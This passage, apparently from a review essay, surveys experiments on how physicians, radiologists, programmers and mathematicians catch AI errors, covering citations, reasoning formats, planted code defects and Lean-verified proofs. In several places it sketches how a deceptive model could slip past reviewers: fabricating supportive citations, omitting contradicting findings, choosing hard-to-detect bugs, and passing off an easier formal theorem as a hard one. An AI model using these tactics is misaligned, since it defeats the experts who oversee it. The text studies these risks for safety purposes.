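Citations can make wrong advice more likely to mislead. Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians whether each citation supported the model's answer. When the physicians' initial answer was right and the model's was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed supportive, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did.

There are few cases, and the citations were not randomly assigned. Questions may be harder when a wrong answer has plausible support, and a physician who already wanted to switch may have read the citations more generously. Still, the result resembles those of the reading experiments, in which advisers used real quotations to defend wrong answers.

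The evidence on written reasoning is more encouraging. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans. One group worked alone and the others got advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. The last two columns show how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4.

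| GPT-4's output | Accuracy compared with no advice | Agreed when diagnosis and explanation were right | Agreed when both were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 points | 90% | 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | +2.5 points | 88% | 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 91% | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was clearly larger than chance would explain. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses no more often than those who saw little or none. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists spot errors, and that a list of five diagnoses made them less likely to consider others.

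But GPT-4 erred on different cases in each format: five with the plain diagnosis, seven with the list and four with the reasoning, so the 80% could partly reflect more tempting errors. More importantly for deception, GPT-4 was reasoning toward its best guess. A model told to defend a wrong diagnosis could leave out the finding that contradicts it, so a radiologist would have no flawed step to notice.

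Some of the radiologists who agreed with a wrong diagnosis might have reached it on their own, because questions that are hard for AI systems tend to be hard for physicians too. On the questions that Chanda and colleagues' model got wrong, 48% of the physicians' first answers were already wrong, compared with 27% on the other questions.

In a real clinic, doctors can examine the patient again or order another test. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports on an AI adviser in African primary care. Independent evaluators considered 115 of its responses, about 8%, potentially harmful. They judged that clinicians had followed the advice fully in 25 cases, partly in 42 and not at all in 48.

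### How much experience helps

The best evidence on experience comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms. The radiologists saw a suggested rating, without an explanation, that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

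| Radiologists | Correct with a right suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37 points |

The most experienced radiologists were misled much less often, but they still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The suggestion was only a number on a rating scale whose neighboring categories can be hard to tell apart, so accuracy probably fell more than it would have in a choice between two distinct diseases.

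In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors chose drug doses, and AI suggestions influenced their choices regardless of their clinical experience. The suggestions had no more influence when they came with a simple explanation of which patient data mattered most.

### Code that passes its tests

Unlike most doctors, programmers can run the work they are judging. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 programmers complete small Python tasks with an AI coding agent. On some tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect but passed the automatic checks. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run their own examples and question the agent.

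Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects. For 79% of the defects they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. By contrast, they readily dealt with defects that made the automatic checks fail. Many of them seem to have taken a passed check as a sign that they could stop looking.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the hidden defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though only seven people called themselves advanced. People also spent nearly twice as long on the tasks whose defects they fixed (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 minutes on the others), but some of that time must have gone into the repair itself. The success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier code performed, though practice could explain part of the rise.

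These participants were mostly not professionals, and experiments on working reviewers have tended to measure other things. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners with an average of seven years in the industry. Labelling code as AI-generated made them look at it for up to 60% longer, but they did not scan it in any more detail. The researchers had planted faults in the code but did not score how many of those faults the practitioners found.

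In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 111 students and 14 professionals to choose between two AI-written repairs for a security flaw, both of which had passed the relevant tests. Participants preferred repairs that were correct and came with a clear explanation of how they removed the flaw. This preference is sensible when the explanation is honest, but a deceptive model could easily exploit it to win approval.

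Better tests can help programmers identify correct code. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, asked 15 programmers, most of them doctoral students, to find the correct program among five AI suggestions. They succeeded 40% of the time, and 84% of the time when an assistant first showed them two test cases and asked whether each was right. The gain does not come purely from better judgment, because the assistant also removed any program that disagreed with their answers, which left fewer wrong programs to choose from.

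In one test case, the program had to find the smallest whole number, counting from 0, missing from the list 1, 2, 4, 6. Everyone agreed with the correct answer, 0, when the assistant proposed it, but half of them wrote 3 when they had to supply the answer themselves. An AI that proposed 3 might have convinced some of these people, and the test would then have eliminated the correct program.

Seeing a program's values change as it runs may also help. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023), all six failures to validate an AI's suggestion came from the group without such a display.

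AI reviewers can now find many errors that people overlook. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested them on past changes to real software, and the best one found 64.2% of the bugs that people had discovered only after accepting the change. But the test excludes bugs that nobody has noticed. The reviewers also did worse on bugs that required reasoning across distant parts of the code, so a deceptive model could make a bug more likely to go undetected by choosing that kind.

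### Proofs checked by reading and proofs checked by Lean

Mathematicians usually judge a proof by reading it, and sometimes they all miss the same mistake. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found the flaw in 1890. Documented cases of experts accepting a flawed AI proof are hard to find, and no experiment seems to have measured how often this happens. One reason may be that AI companies now release their most important proofs in a form a computer can check.

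On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities that we can calculate from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), they are:

Determinant = ad − bc

Permanent = ad + bc

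For larger tables, the determinant and the permanent both combine one product for every way of picking a single entry from each row and column. The permanent adds all these products. The determinant subtracts half of them, which allows shortcuts, so the number of steps grows only moderately with the size of the table. The new proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. Over ordinary numbers, the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

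Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks whether each step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results. Lean would reject the proof from an earlier section that 2 = 1, because cancelling (a − b) from both sides requires a proof that a − b is not zero, which is impossible when a = b. Confident wording and elegant layout do not affect the result. A reader who trusts Lean therefore doesn't have to trust the argument, however long it is or whoever wrote it.

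The reader still has to check that the formal statement means what people take it to mean. Suppose that someone formalizing VP ≠ VNP made one of two slips (both invented, and not faults in either release):

- The definitions use arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. Adding and subtracting are then the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and does have a shortcut. The statement is now false, and Lean will reject every attempt to prove it.
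- The definitions leave out negative numbers, so that calculations can only add and multiply positive ones. The statement is still true, but Mark Jerrum and Marc Snir proved it in 1982. Lean will accept a proof, and a careless reader will think that the famous problem has fallen.

So the mistakes to worry about are the ones that make a theorem easier to prove. A deceptive model would also use these, since it could prove an easy statement and describe it as a hard one.

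Readers can also check a proof's assumptions. Mintpath's *p-neq-np-lean* is a Lean project that advertises a machine-verified proof of P ≠ NP, the best-known problem in theoretical computer science. Its description discloses two axioms and presents them as classical results with published proofs. Lean accepts axioms without proof, so readers must judge whether both are true and correctly stated. Another Lean project, *P vs NP* (2026), is labeled "Honest Status" and acknowledges that its key premise is unproved. Lean can confirm that the conclusion follows from that premise, but not that the conclusion is true.

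The public description of a mathematical result can overstate it even when the mathematics is right. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The paper and Lean version that followed supported a narrower claim, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Lean also played a major role in the rival project of Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. OpenAI's result allows an outside force to act on the fluid, while the result Buckmaster and Alpöge released in November does not. Lean can check either proof, but a person has to notice this difference between the problems they solve.

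Checking a statement is usually much less work than checking a proof. In August 2026 OpenAI published 249 pages of solutions to ten open problems, each with a Lean proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. Someone who trusts Lean can concentrate on the ten statements and their definitions. Checking these still requires a specialist, but it takes hours or days instead of months.

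### From lay readers to experts

Expertise should give people some protection from deceptive explanations, because experts start with more right answers and often have good reasons for them. In Jones and colleagues' puzzles, confidence protected mainly people who were right. But expert-level work can take so long to check that even a specialist has to accept parts of it on trust, which should leave them open to deception about those parts.

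In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Some of the reviews made claims about the papers' computer code. One scientist checked several of these claims with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, and admitted that they had not gone through the code by hand to verify another. Using such a tool saves time, but the scientist then relies on a second AI system to judge the first.

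A doctor with a real patient has far more reason to check an AI's explanation than a doctor with a written case, because a mistake could harm the patient. Doctors may therefore do better in practice than in the medical experiments. But a full schedule leaves them less time to check, which has the opposite effect.

Someone evaluating a new drug design or a research plan has no answer key and may never learn that an AI's argument was wrong. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues improved after seeing their results, but a reviewer who gets no results can't improve this way.

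Experts may also misread the results they get. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians gave those patients more doses, and then judged the drug more effective for them.

We can't infer from results on trivia or school mathematics how often experts will accept wrong answers. Trivia players in the experiments had little knowledge and no way to check the answers, while readers of school mathematics could check everything in a few minutes. A specialist reading a long technical argument has plenty of knowledge but can check only some of the argument, and the experiments with lay people never tested that combination. Specialists could be easier or harder to deceive than trivia players.

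There is a good case that professionals are harder to deceive. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers after seeing the AI's advice and abandoned only 23 right ones. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed right diagnoses three times as often as wrong ones. Advanced programmers found more than three times as many hidden defects as beginners, and the most experienced radiologists lost the least accuracy on mammograms. Professionals also have tools that the quiz players lacked, such as test suites and Lean.

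This convincingly describes how experts handle accidental errors from a system that is usually right. It is less reassuring about deception, because experts seem to rely on signs that a deceiver can remove. Physicians were very good at rejecting wrong answers when the citations looked irrelevant, but poor at it when the citations looked supportive. A model built to mislead would always provide citations that looked supportive. It could also give false answers only on the questions where experts are least sure.

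Tools are a stronger defense than knowledge alone, since Lean rejects a false step however persuasive the explanation is. But they can check only what someone has stated precisely, and no program can certify a diagnosis the way Lean certifies a proof. Tools also help only if people use them. The doctors in Pakistan could open their usual references, and the programmers could run any test they liked.
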